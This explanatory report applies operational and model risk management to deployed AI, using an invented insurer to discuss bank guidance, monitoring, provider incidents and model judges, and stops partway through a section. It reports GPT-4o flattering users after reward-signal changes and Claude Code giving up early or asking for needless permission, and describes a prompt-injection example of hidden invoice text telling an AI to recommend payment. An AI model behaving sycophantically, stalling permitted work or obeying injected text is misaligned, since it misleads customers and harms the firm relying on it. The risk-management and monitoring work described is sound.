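# Operational risk management for deployed AI: adversarial testing, output-quality monitoring and the evaluation of AI decisions

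## What is operational risk management, and what does AI change in it?

Operational risk is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Managing it means identifying where a firm could suffer such losses, putting safeguards in place, and learning from those that still occur. The definition comes from bank regulation and appears in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Definitions and application* (2023), a chapter of the international rules on how much capital a bank must hold against such losses. Firms outside banking now use the same vocabulary.

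An insurance company faces risk from each source. A process fails when the company pays a claim twice because there is no check for duplicates. A person fails when a claims handler misreads a policy, or steals. A system fails when the payment software stops for a day. External events include a flood that closes the office and a gang filing forged claims.

The definition includes legal risk, including fines, damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and later settles with the customer, the settlement is an operational loss, but any business the insurer loses because of the bad publicity is not, at least for calculating capital.

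### The usual tools

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Operational risk* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks, describes the handful of tools that most large firms use. Firms usually start with a self-assessment, in which the people who run an activity write down what could go wrong, how bad it would be without safeguards (the inherent risk), how well the existing safeguards work, and what risk remains (the residual risk). A claims department might record that forged claims would be very expensive if nobody checked, that a second signature on large payments stops most forgeries, and that small ones still get through.

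A key risk indicator is a measured quantity with set limits, and someone must act when it crosses one. An insurer might track the share of claims that wait longer than thirty days. If the share reaches 5%, the head of claims has to explain it, and if it reaches 10%, the matter goes to the board. Firms also keep records of their losses and near misses, including the cost, the cause if they know it, and the dates when the event occurred and when somebody discovered it. Scenario analysis deals with events that have not happened yet. Managers and specialists work together through a rare and severe event, such as a storm that brings in a year's worth of claims in one week while the office has no power.

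Incident management is a firm's fixed routine for reporting an incident, limiting the damage, finding the cause and fixing the weakness that allowed it. The firm uses what it learns in its next self-assessment. It can also check the results of one tool against another. If a department rates its residual risk as low but has a long record of losses, the rating is wrong.

Responsibility for all this is divided using a scheme called the three lines. The first line is the business. The head of claims, for example, owns the risks of paying claims and has to run the safeguards. The second line is a risk department that does not report to the business and questions its assessments. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two do what they claim. In a small firm, the scheme can be applied as a rule that nobody reviews their own work.

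### Model risk management

Banks added a separate discipline for quantitative models. A credit-scoring model, for example, is a formula fitted to past loans that estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. Its estimates can be wrong even when it runs without any technical fault. In 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on checking models. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued much broader guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the Fed's number for it.

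The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes two ways a bank can lose money through a model. The model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for a purpose it does not fit. The guidance calls for validation to address both risks. Validation checks that the model is fit for its intended use and is generally done by people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result. They study the model's design and the data behind it, vary the inputs to see whether the outputs change sharply, and monitor the model once it is in use. If they find serious deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits. The same requirements apply to models bought from outside.

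A central part of validation is comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default within a year. The bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so it should fall between roughly 267 and 333 about 95% of the time. If 420 borrowers default, the bank has to find out whether the model left something out, the economy worsened, or the defaults had a common cause.

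The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get a model changed. In 2011 they said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers must gain nothing from a favourable verdict, understand the model, and have enough standing that the business cannot ignore them. The agencies also recognised that a model's users are uneven critics, because they seldom complain about errors in their own favour. This matters for insurers, because a system that wrongly refuses valid claims makes the claims department's figures look better.

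On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Fed as SR 26-2 and by the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13, keeps effective challenge, validation and the comparison with outcomes, but in looser form. The agencies now expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They judge a validation by its rigour and no longer by where the validators sit in the organisation. The withdrawn text offers firms more detail on method. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists the practical detail that was removed, including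 passages on benchmarking and on the analysis of overrides, where staff set a model's output aside.

The most important change here is in a footnote, where the agencies excluded generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that take a series of actions to reach a goal) from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning version of the credit score. Even without the footnote, much of what a chatbot does would have fitted the guidance badly, because both the old and the new definition of a model require a quantitative output, which excludes a paragraph telling a customer what her policy covers.

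American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, reports that the American Bankers Association, the industry's lobby, welcomed the room for innovation. The column itself is more critical. It argues that SR 11-7 suited language models badly, and that the agencies were right to withdraw it but wrong to put nothing in its place. That is slightly overstated. The footnote refers banks to their general risk management for anything the guidance leaves out, so they must still control these systems, but they no longer have an agreed method for doing so. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June 2026 news report that relies on unnamed sources, describes examiners using their existing frameworks, including model risk management, to question banks about AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the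 bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced the agencies' request for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems.

### An insurer's assistant

The insurer in this example and all its figures are invented. It has bought access to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that composes its answers one fragment at a time. The company that develops or supplies such a system is the provider, and the company that uses it in its work, here the insurer, is the deployer. The insurer has built an assistant on top of the model, with written instructions and access to its policy documents. The assistant answers 10,000 customer requests a day, mostly questions about what a policy covers. It also reads the files for about 1,000 claims a month and recommends whether to pay, but a claims handler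 makes the decision.

None of the bank guidance binds this insurer, but it would be foolish to ignore it, because the insurer now faces a problem that bank supervisors have worked on for a quarter of a century, which is that a system can run normally and still give wrong results. The old methods suit recommendations on claims better than answers to customers. A recommendation to pay or refuse a claim resembles a model's prediction, and a later investigation or appeal may show whether it was right. Often no later event shows whether an answer to a customer's question was right.

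If the insurer let the assistant pay claims and write to customers without a handler, the assistant would be an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. A 2026 Deloitte report cited by American Banker found that close to three-quarters of companies plan to deploy autonomous agents within two years, while 21% have a mature way of governing them. The share of companies already using agents could be much lower than the share planning to.

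### Six assumptions that AI systems strain

The tools described so far depend on assumptions about the systems they monitor. Few people wrote these assumptions down, because they mostly hold for payment software and several of them hold for credit scores.

Software testers usually assume that the same input gives the same output, so a test that passes once will keep passing until somebody changes something. This is true of a credit-scoring model, which, once fitted, gives the same score for the same applicant data every time. But at each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two customers who type the same question can therefore get different answers. An operator can set the software to always pick the most likely fragment, which removes most of the variation,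 but a customer who words the question slightly differently may still get a different answer.

With generative systems, and agents built on them, a pass or fail on a single run means little, so testers have to estimate an error rate from repeated runs. Suppose the insurer's assistant gets one particular question about flood cover wrong 5% of the time. A tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer. If she asks it ten times, she still has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors (0.95 to the tenth power). If 200 customers ask that question each day, about ten of them will get a wrong answer.

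Operational risk management also assumes that failure is visible. Loss records, incident routines and many risk indicators depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. Broken payment software usually stops or produces an error message. A wrong credit score looks exactly like a right one, but the bank can detect the error later by comparing scores with repayments. A language model can word a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the error may never be corrected. If an insurer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that his policy excludes flood damage, he may not file a claim. The insurer's loss record then stays empty, because the customer bears the loss and nobody has discovered the error. The assistant can therefore fail for a month while every technical reading is normal. This problem affects every kind of AI that gives answers or advice, and it is worst where there is no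 later outcome to check the output against.

Change control assumes that the firm decides when its systems change. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted a model's code protected so that only approved people could change it, and every change logged. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision likewise discusses mainly changes that a bank initiates, with a risk assessment by the business and a challenge from the risk department. A deployer that uses a language model over the provider's network cannot control changes to it this way. The provider can adjust the model, its safety filters or the hidden instructions that accompany each request without the change appearing in the deployer's own log. A vendor may also add AI functions to a product that a bank already uses before the bank understands how its risks have changed, a danger raised in National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework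 for Banks' Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

This weakness depends more on who runs the system than on what kind of AI it is. A credit-scoring system that a bank rents from a vendor has the same weakness. A language model that a firm runs on its own machines, from its own copy, changes only when the firm changes it. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which helps until the provider retires that version.

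A related habit, with a different cause, is treating one validation as good for a year. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least annually, with monitoring in between and a new validation after every material change. In practice, the work came to follow the annual cycle, which suited models whose surroundings changed slowly. Every AI system can drift, meaning that the inputs, the system, or the relation between inputs and correct answers can change over time. A credit score drifts, usually over months, when the economy turns or the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer.

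The insurer's assistant can be out of date within days, even if nobody has changed the model itself. A product manager may rewrite two lines of its instructions, somebody may load new policy terms without removing the old ones, or a storm may bring in questions that no tester thought of. Any of these can alter thousands of answers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the OCC has warned its examiners that validation at a single point in time may not suffice where updates, prompts or third parties change how a system behaves. The case for more frequent checks is strongest for language models and agents, because their behaviour depends on a lot of text that many people can edit. For a stable scoring model with a well-understood population, an annual review and ordinary monitoring may still be enough.

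A fifth assumption, which hardly needed stating before, is that inputs are data and not instructions. In the 2011 guidance, a model has an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component. A loan applicant can make her score wrong by lying about her income, but nothing she enters can make the formula do anything except compute a score. A language model, however, receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one continuous text, and nothing in its design reliably separates them. A claimant could add a line in white letters to a repair invoice, telling any AI system that reads the file to recommend payment. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Any system that passes outside text to a language model is vulnerable to it, unlike models that take fixed numerical fields. The damage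 it can cause grows with what the system has permission to do.

The last assumption, which underlies the way firms use spot checks and second signatures, is that errors are independent of one another. Thirty claims handlers make different mistakes, and one who misunderstands a clause spoils only her own cases, whereas a single system that misreads the clause does so in every file where it matters. Suppose that 2% of the insurer's 1,000 monthly recommendations are wrong on average. If the errors are independent, about 20 recommendations a month will be wrong, and nearly always between 11 and 29. Suppose instead that the assistant is normally faultless, but that in 8% of months some change makes it misread the clause on water damage, which governs 250 claims. The average is still 20 a month, but roughly eleven months in twelve have no errors and the others have 250. A check in one randomly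 chosen month would have a 92% chance of finding nothing.

This applies to any model that a firm uses on many cases, including credit scores. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that common data, assumptions or methods could make several models fail together, and the Federal Reserve repeats the warning in the 2026 text. Language models widen the problem because many firms build on the products of a few providers, so one fault can appear at competing insurers in the same week. When several agents work in sequence, each also inherits the mistakes of the one before it.

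Second checks lose value for the same reason. If two readers each independently miss one faulty recommendation in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if both readers are copies of the same language model, with the same blind spots, they can both miss as many as one in ten.

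## Why can an AI service be running and still be failing?

The usual technical measurements record whether a service delivers a reply, but not what the reply says. When a customer of the invented insurer types a question, the insurer's software passes it to the provider, whose servers send back a reply with a three-digit status code. 200 means success, 429 means the sender has made too many requests, and 500 or above means the server failed. Availability, or uptime, is the share of requests, or of time, for which the service responds without a technical error. Latency is how long a reply takes.

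Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant whether her insurance policy covers flood damage. The policy does cover it, but two seconds later the assistant replies, in good English, that it does not. The server returns the status code 200 because it received a request and sent back some text. The reply counts as a success in the availability figure, improves the average latency and adds no error to the count, because no software compares the text with the policy.

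If the assistant has 99.95% availability, 5 of its 10,000 daily requests fail. Those customers see an error message and can try again, and if failures rise to 500 a day, an alarm alerts an engineer. If the assistant also has a fault rate of 4%, meaning that 4% of its outputs fail the insurer's written quality criteria, about 400 customers a day get a faulty answer and no alarm sounds. Perfect availability would prevent the 5 failed requests but would still leave about 400 faulty answers a day.

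Engineers knew about this problem by 2016. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from a book published that year on running large computer services, recommends monitoring latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). It counts a reply with the success code 200 but the wrong content as an error, and says that only a test of the whole system, from request to reply, can catch such errors. Such a test is easy to write for an ordinary web service, where a tester can request a customer's balance and compare it with the database. When a chatbot gives a free-text answer about flood cover, there is no stored answer to compare it with, so firms tend to monitor what they can count. For example, a ready-made Google Cloud dashboard for firms running chatbots shows the number of queries, the volume of text, latency and errors.

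### What providers promise

Contracts for hosted models have the same gap. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for renting language models, counts a request as an error only if it returns a 500 code. AWS calculates availability for each five-minute interval, averages the intervals over the month, and credits the customer 10% of the charges if the average falls below 99.9%. A complete 40-minute outage in a 30-day month leaves the average at about 99.91%, so the insurer would get no credit, even if the outage came in its busiest hour.

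Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* promises 99.5% uptime for most of Google's Gemini models. Downtime counts only when more than 5% of requests fail with server errors for at least five minutes in a row. A service that returned server errors on a steady 4% of requests all month would therefore have 100% uptime. Customers who reserve capacity also get a speed target for some models, but Google Cloud measures speed only on replies with the success code 200, so a wrong answer that arrives quickly helps to meet the target. Google Cloud does not promise in these terms that any answer will be correct.

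Public status pages are a rough guide even to availability. OpenAI explains in a note on its incident notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that its availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so one customer can have much lower availability than the figures suggest.

Firms should still keep these metrics, because outages are common. On one Thursday in early September 2026, users in more than 70 countries reported trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Gândul. At the peak, nearly 38,000 people in the United States complained about ChatGPT and only about 435 about Gemini, so the four services probably did not fail to the same degree. Even so, an insurer with a backup provider should not rule out both providers failing on the same day.

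Technical metrics also cover every request, cost little, and make it fairly clear whether something broke, which makes repairs fast. RBC-Ukraine's news report *Глобальний збій у ChatGPT* (2026) describes errors in conversations with GPT-6 that OpenAI resolved in about 49 minutes in November 2026. Faults in the content of answers can last much longer.

### Three incidents

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that deliver the company's Claude models. On 5 August 2025, the company's software began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to take in very long texts. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which sent many more to the wrong ones. The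 share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

The fault affected far more people than the 0.8% suggests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is expected when people send many messages. If 1% of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 36 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The errors were not independent, though, because routing was "sticky". A user's follow-up messages tended to reach the same wrong server, so some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests also depended on where customers had bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's.

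Updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two bugs. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips made the models occasionally choose a fragment of text that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug involved a shortcut that finds the most probable next fragments only approximately, to save time. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most probable fragment sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper error in the shortcut. The same question could then be answered properly on one attempt and badly on the next. Anthropic does not say what share of traffic either of these bugs affected.

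Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day. They corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and the correction took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on its status page, gave customers dates and affected models on 9 September, five weeks after the fault began.

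Anthropic ran standard test sets and safety evaluations, measured performance, had engineers try the system, and released changes to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a small decline is hard to distinguish from chance variation. It also did not run its quality tests continuously on the servers that customers were using, where the routing error was. Its privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read customers' conversations, slowed the investigation further.

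An insurer would have had little chance of spotting this bug in its first weeks. If 0.8% of its requests had gone to the wrong servers, 80 of its 10,000 daily answers would have come from them. Someone who read 100 answers a day would normally find about four faulty ones, and the bug would have added less than one.

Anthropic's next documented decline came from product decisions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, traces it to three changes. One involved effort, a setting that governs how much Claude models reason in text before they answer. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because some users had to wait so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its own tests had found slightly weaker results and much shorter waits at medium effort. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product,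 but users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent, and most never changed the setting back. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

On 26 March the company made another change, to speed up sessions that users resumed after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude Code therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that users had left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

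This bug did leave a technical trace. The shortened history no longer matched the copy stored on the servers, so they had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some customers' usage allowances ran out early. A customer who tracked consumption per task might have noticed a change, but could not have told from it that the answers were worse.

The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline in the evaluations it ran. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The score on one of these fell by 3% for both models they tested, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic does not say what that evaluation measures.

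Anthropic does not say what share of traffic each of the three changes affected. It says that each change affected a different group of users at a different time, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. It also says that the API, the connection through which other firms' software reaches its models, was unaffected. If so, an insurer whose own assistant used the API would not have been affected.

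The best outside evidence on this episode comes from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, who analysed her company's records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she found that the tool had shifted from researching before it edited code towards editing straight away. TechRadar reports that she also counted how often an automatic check caught the tool giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. That timing fits Anthropic's dates better than her claim that the decline began around February, before the earliest change that Anthropic admits to. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything she claimed.

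OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, because its measures of quality favoured a faulty version of its model. After an update, GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during one stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check.

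OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say what share of conversations the fault affected. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, but that figure does not show how many people were harmed, because flattery does little harm in some conversations, such as a request for a recipe.

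OpenAI's evaluations had looked good before the release, and so had the results of an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discourage it, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025). Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. An insurer could make the same mistake if it judged its assistant on customer satisfaction alone, because customers would give high marks to an assistant that told them every claim was covered.

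### How the incidents resemble one another

None of the providers describes these events as an outage. Requests still produced replies, and most people affected by the Anthropic bugs got a mix of good and bad ones. The over-agreeable GPT-4o reached far more people at once, but its fault also depended on the conversation.

Most of the problems at Anthropic came from attempts to save time or computing effort. All three of the 2026 changes were meant to shorten waits or answers. In 2025, two of the bugs involved optimisations for speed, and a routine change in how servers shared the work made the routing error much worse. OpenAI's update was different, because the company wanted more helpful and pleasing answers. A deployer should therefore expect any change to affect quality, even one the provider describes as an improvement.

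All of these systems had passed tests, but the tests did not cover what went wrong. Anthropic needed a broader set of evaluations to see the effect of its length limit, and OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so more of the same tests would not have helped either company much.

Users noticed the Anthropic declines before the company confirmed them, and user feedback helped alert OpenAI after its release. But complaints are an unreliable signal, and a firm that investigated every wave of them would waste a lot of effort. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, many users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed it significantly.

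The insurer may not even get complaints, because its customers may never discover that an answer was wrong. A programmer finds out that code is bad when it does not run, but loses this advantage when the work is automated. A user quoted by InfoQ says that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but goes unnoticed in automated pipelines until several tasks later.

These are mainly the providers' own accounts, and no outsider has checked them against the server records. They are also a skewed sample, because the companies explained faults that users had already noticed, and unnoticed faults produce no such accounts. Public pressure affects how much the companies reveal. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first statement as relatively thin, then compared its later, longer one to a good outage report.

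Anthropic's April 2026 statement that it never intentionally degrades its models needs careful reading. It can be true of the models themselves, but Anthropic had deliberately lowered the effort setting, knowing that results would be slightly weaker. The distinction doesn't change the quality of the answers customers get.

A deployer sees less than these companies did. It has no record of which server handled a request, it may not learn that the provider changed anything, and it cannot compare its complaints with those of thousands of other customers. Anthropic had all of this information and still took weeks to diagnose the problem. But the insurer has the advantage of knowing what its policies cover, and it can usually read its assistant's conversations, which Anthropic's engineers often could not do with theirs. Laurenzo's audit is an example of what a customer can find in its own records.

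### A survey of monitoring practice

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied how organisations monitor AI systems after release. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The appendix on method gives total workshop attendance as over 250, but its figures for the separate events (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and extracts from the papers into themes and arrived at six categories of monitoring. The questions in the table are slightly reworded from the report, and the examples apply them to the invented insurer.

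| Category | Question | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do its recommendations on claims still agree with those of experienced handlers? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does it reply within three seconds and without server errors? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do customers understand the answers and know that a machine wrote them? |
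| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can hidden text in a repair invoice change a recommendation? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Does the insurer keep the records that the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group of customers? |

Operational monitoring tracks availability, latency and error codes to check that service is consistent, while whether the system works as intended falls under functionality. A system can do well on one and badly on the other, as the Claude models did in August 2025.

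Output quality fits less neatly into one category. The definition of human factors includes ensuring high-quality outputs, so an incorrect answer about flood cover could belong there or under functionality. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. A firm that gave each category to a different department would have to decide which one is responsible for correct answers, or two departments might each leave the task to the other.

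The document's main finding is that people across the field agree on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". It lists only two difficulties under operational monitoring, scattered logs and costs beyond computing, but five under functionality. Practitioners at the workshops said they had trouble detecting drift and lacked baselines and limits for deciding when a system had become worse. They also lacked agreed correct answers to compare outputs with, which in live use often arrive late, cost a lot, or never appear. Asking users is not an easy substitute. One participant expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

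This is evidence about what practitioners find hard. It does not show that the available methods fail, because Rao and colleagues tested none of them. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, and some chose more than one role. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it misses more than a year of work on the subject. A firm like the insurer can buy software that counts server errors, but it probably still has too few agreed correct answers, because no supplier can sell it a ready-made list of what its own policies cover.

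## How can a firm measure output quality and notice when it changes?

A firm measures output quality by having people who know the subject read a sample of its system's outputs and count the faulty ones. Once the firm knows how often a language model misclassifies outputs, it can use that model to check those that nobody has time to read. To notice a change, the firm repeats the measurement and works out whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. As before, the insurer's figures are invented.

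### Criteria, sample and graders

Graders need a written definition of a fault, because one grader will forgive a missing detail that another considers serious. The insurer might call an answer faulty if it contradicts the customer's policy, invents a term, omits a condition or deadline that would change what the customer does next, reveals another person's data, or decides a matter that the insurer reserves for its staff. Adding a few borderline answers, each with a verdict and a reason, will prevent more disputes than a longer definition.

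Recommendations on claims need their own criteria. Graders check whether a recommendation follows from the policy and the documents in the file when it was made. Whether the claim later proves fraudulent is a separate question that can take months to answer.

A firm should judge each criterion separately, with a yes or no, because a single mark out of five would hide a failure on one of them. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on language models in finance, warns that a system may do well on tone and fluency but fail on factual grounding, privacy or the decision to pass a case to a person. NIST, in the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, also asks organisations to record which risks they have decided not to measure, and why.

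The insurer then draws a random sample from the log of all answers, with each answer equally likely to be chosen. Answers that customers complained about or that a developer happened to look at can't replace this sample, because nobody knows how they differ from the rest.

A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Suppose 10% of requests are about whether the policy covers a particular loss, where a wrong answer can lose the customer a claim. A random sample of 600 answers would include only about 60 of these, so the insurer draws 300 answers from this high-risk group and 300 from the rest. Its graders find 30 faults in the high-risk group (10%) and 10 in the rest (3.3%).

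Adding these up gives 40 faults in 600 answers, or 6.7%. This overstates the overall rate because half the sample comes from the high-risk group, which makes up only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each group's rate by its share of requests gives 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or 4%. Compared with a purely random sample of 600, including extra high-risk cases widens the 95% margin of error for the overall rate from about ±1.6 to ±1.9 percentage points, but narrows it for the high-risk group from ±7.6 to ±3.4.

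Two people should grade at least part of the sample without seeing each other's verdicts. When faults are rare, their rate of agreement is misleading. If each grader marks 10 of 200 answers as faulty, but never the same ones, they still agree on 90% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two graders check 200 answers and each marks 10 as faulty, with 6 marked by both. They agree on 192 answers, or 96%. Two people who each marked 5% of answers at random would agree on 90.5% (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

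The 8 disputed answers are more useful than the statistic. If the graders read a criterion differently, the insurer should rewrite it. If the policy itself is ambiguous, human staff will have trouble with it too. A third person can settle the disputed cases. The people who built the assistant should not be its only graders. NIST recommends regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both.

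### A language model as judge

One person would need 30 hours to review 600 answers at three minutes each. A model judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs against written criteria, could read all 10,000 of the day's answers. The insurer would give it each question and answer, the policy wording and the criteria, and ask for a verdict on each criterion. Without the policy wording, it could only assess whether an answer sounds right.

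Such a judge can miss faulty answers or flag sound ones. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers it passes. For the insurer to measure both, people must grade a random sample of the answers the judge has assessed. If they graded only flagged answers, they would learn how many flags were false alarms but not how many faults the judge missed.

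Model judges can be very lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models assessed programming feedback on 366 incorrect programs from high schools. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge like this can flag about the right share of answers while missing most of the faults. Suppose 4% of answers are faulty, and the judge catches 25% of those but also flags 4% of the sound answers. It would flag 4.8% of all answers, close to the true fault rate, yet it would miss three faults in four, and nearly 80% of its flags would be false alarms. If the fault rate doubled to 8%, the flagged share would rise only to 5.7%.

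Good written criteria help a model judge grade more like human experts, but they do not eliminate its leniency. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional finance tasks, detailed grading instructions raised the correlation between a model judge's scores and human experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62. Even with the instructions, the judge consistently scored the work higher than the experts did.

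Judges' verdicts can also depend on things unrelated to quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a standard set of cases for checking model judges. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts by the weakest judge, a small Qwen3 model, and 14.7% of those by MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. Adding harmless padding to an answer also changed verdicts, far more often for the weak judge. An insurer avoids the ordering problem when it has the judge assess one answer at a time, but not when the judge has to choose between answers from an old version and a new one. The insurer can detect the problem by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

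*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve such biases, including answer length, position, gender and race, and found that most judges had several severe ones. One of the strong judges it names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now well behind the best models, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Evidence from LLMBar suggests that better judges are less biased, but none of those tested was unbiased.

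Researchers disagree more about whether judge models favour answers from their own model or similar ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models grading medical answers ranked their own answers higher than other judges did. It ran each condition once and had no physicians' grades for comparison, so some of the favoured answers may have been better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found a preference for models from the same family or models that behave similarly. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test whose judges graded answers from their own model families, found no strong pattern of this kind. For the insurer, using a judge from a different provider than the assistant's is a precaution that sacrifices little accuracy.

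Adding judges helps less than it seems to because their errors are correlated. In the LLMBar study, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 judges and about 0.7 within MiniMax juries. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging five votes reduces random error only as much as 1.3 independent votes would (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7)). The insurer would do better to spend the money on human grading.

### Correcting the judge's count

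If a firm knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged share to the true fault rate. Flags come from two places, the faulty answers that the judge catches and the sound answers that it wrongly flags:

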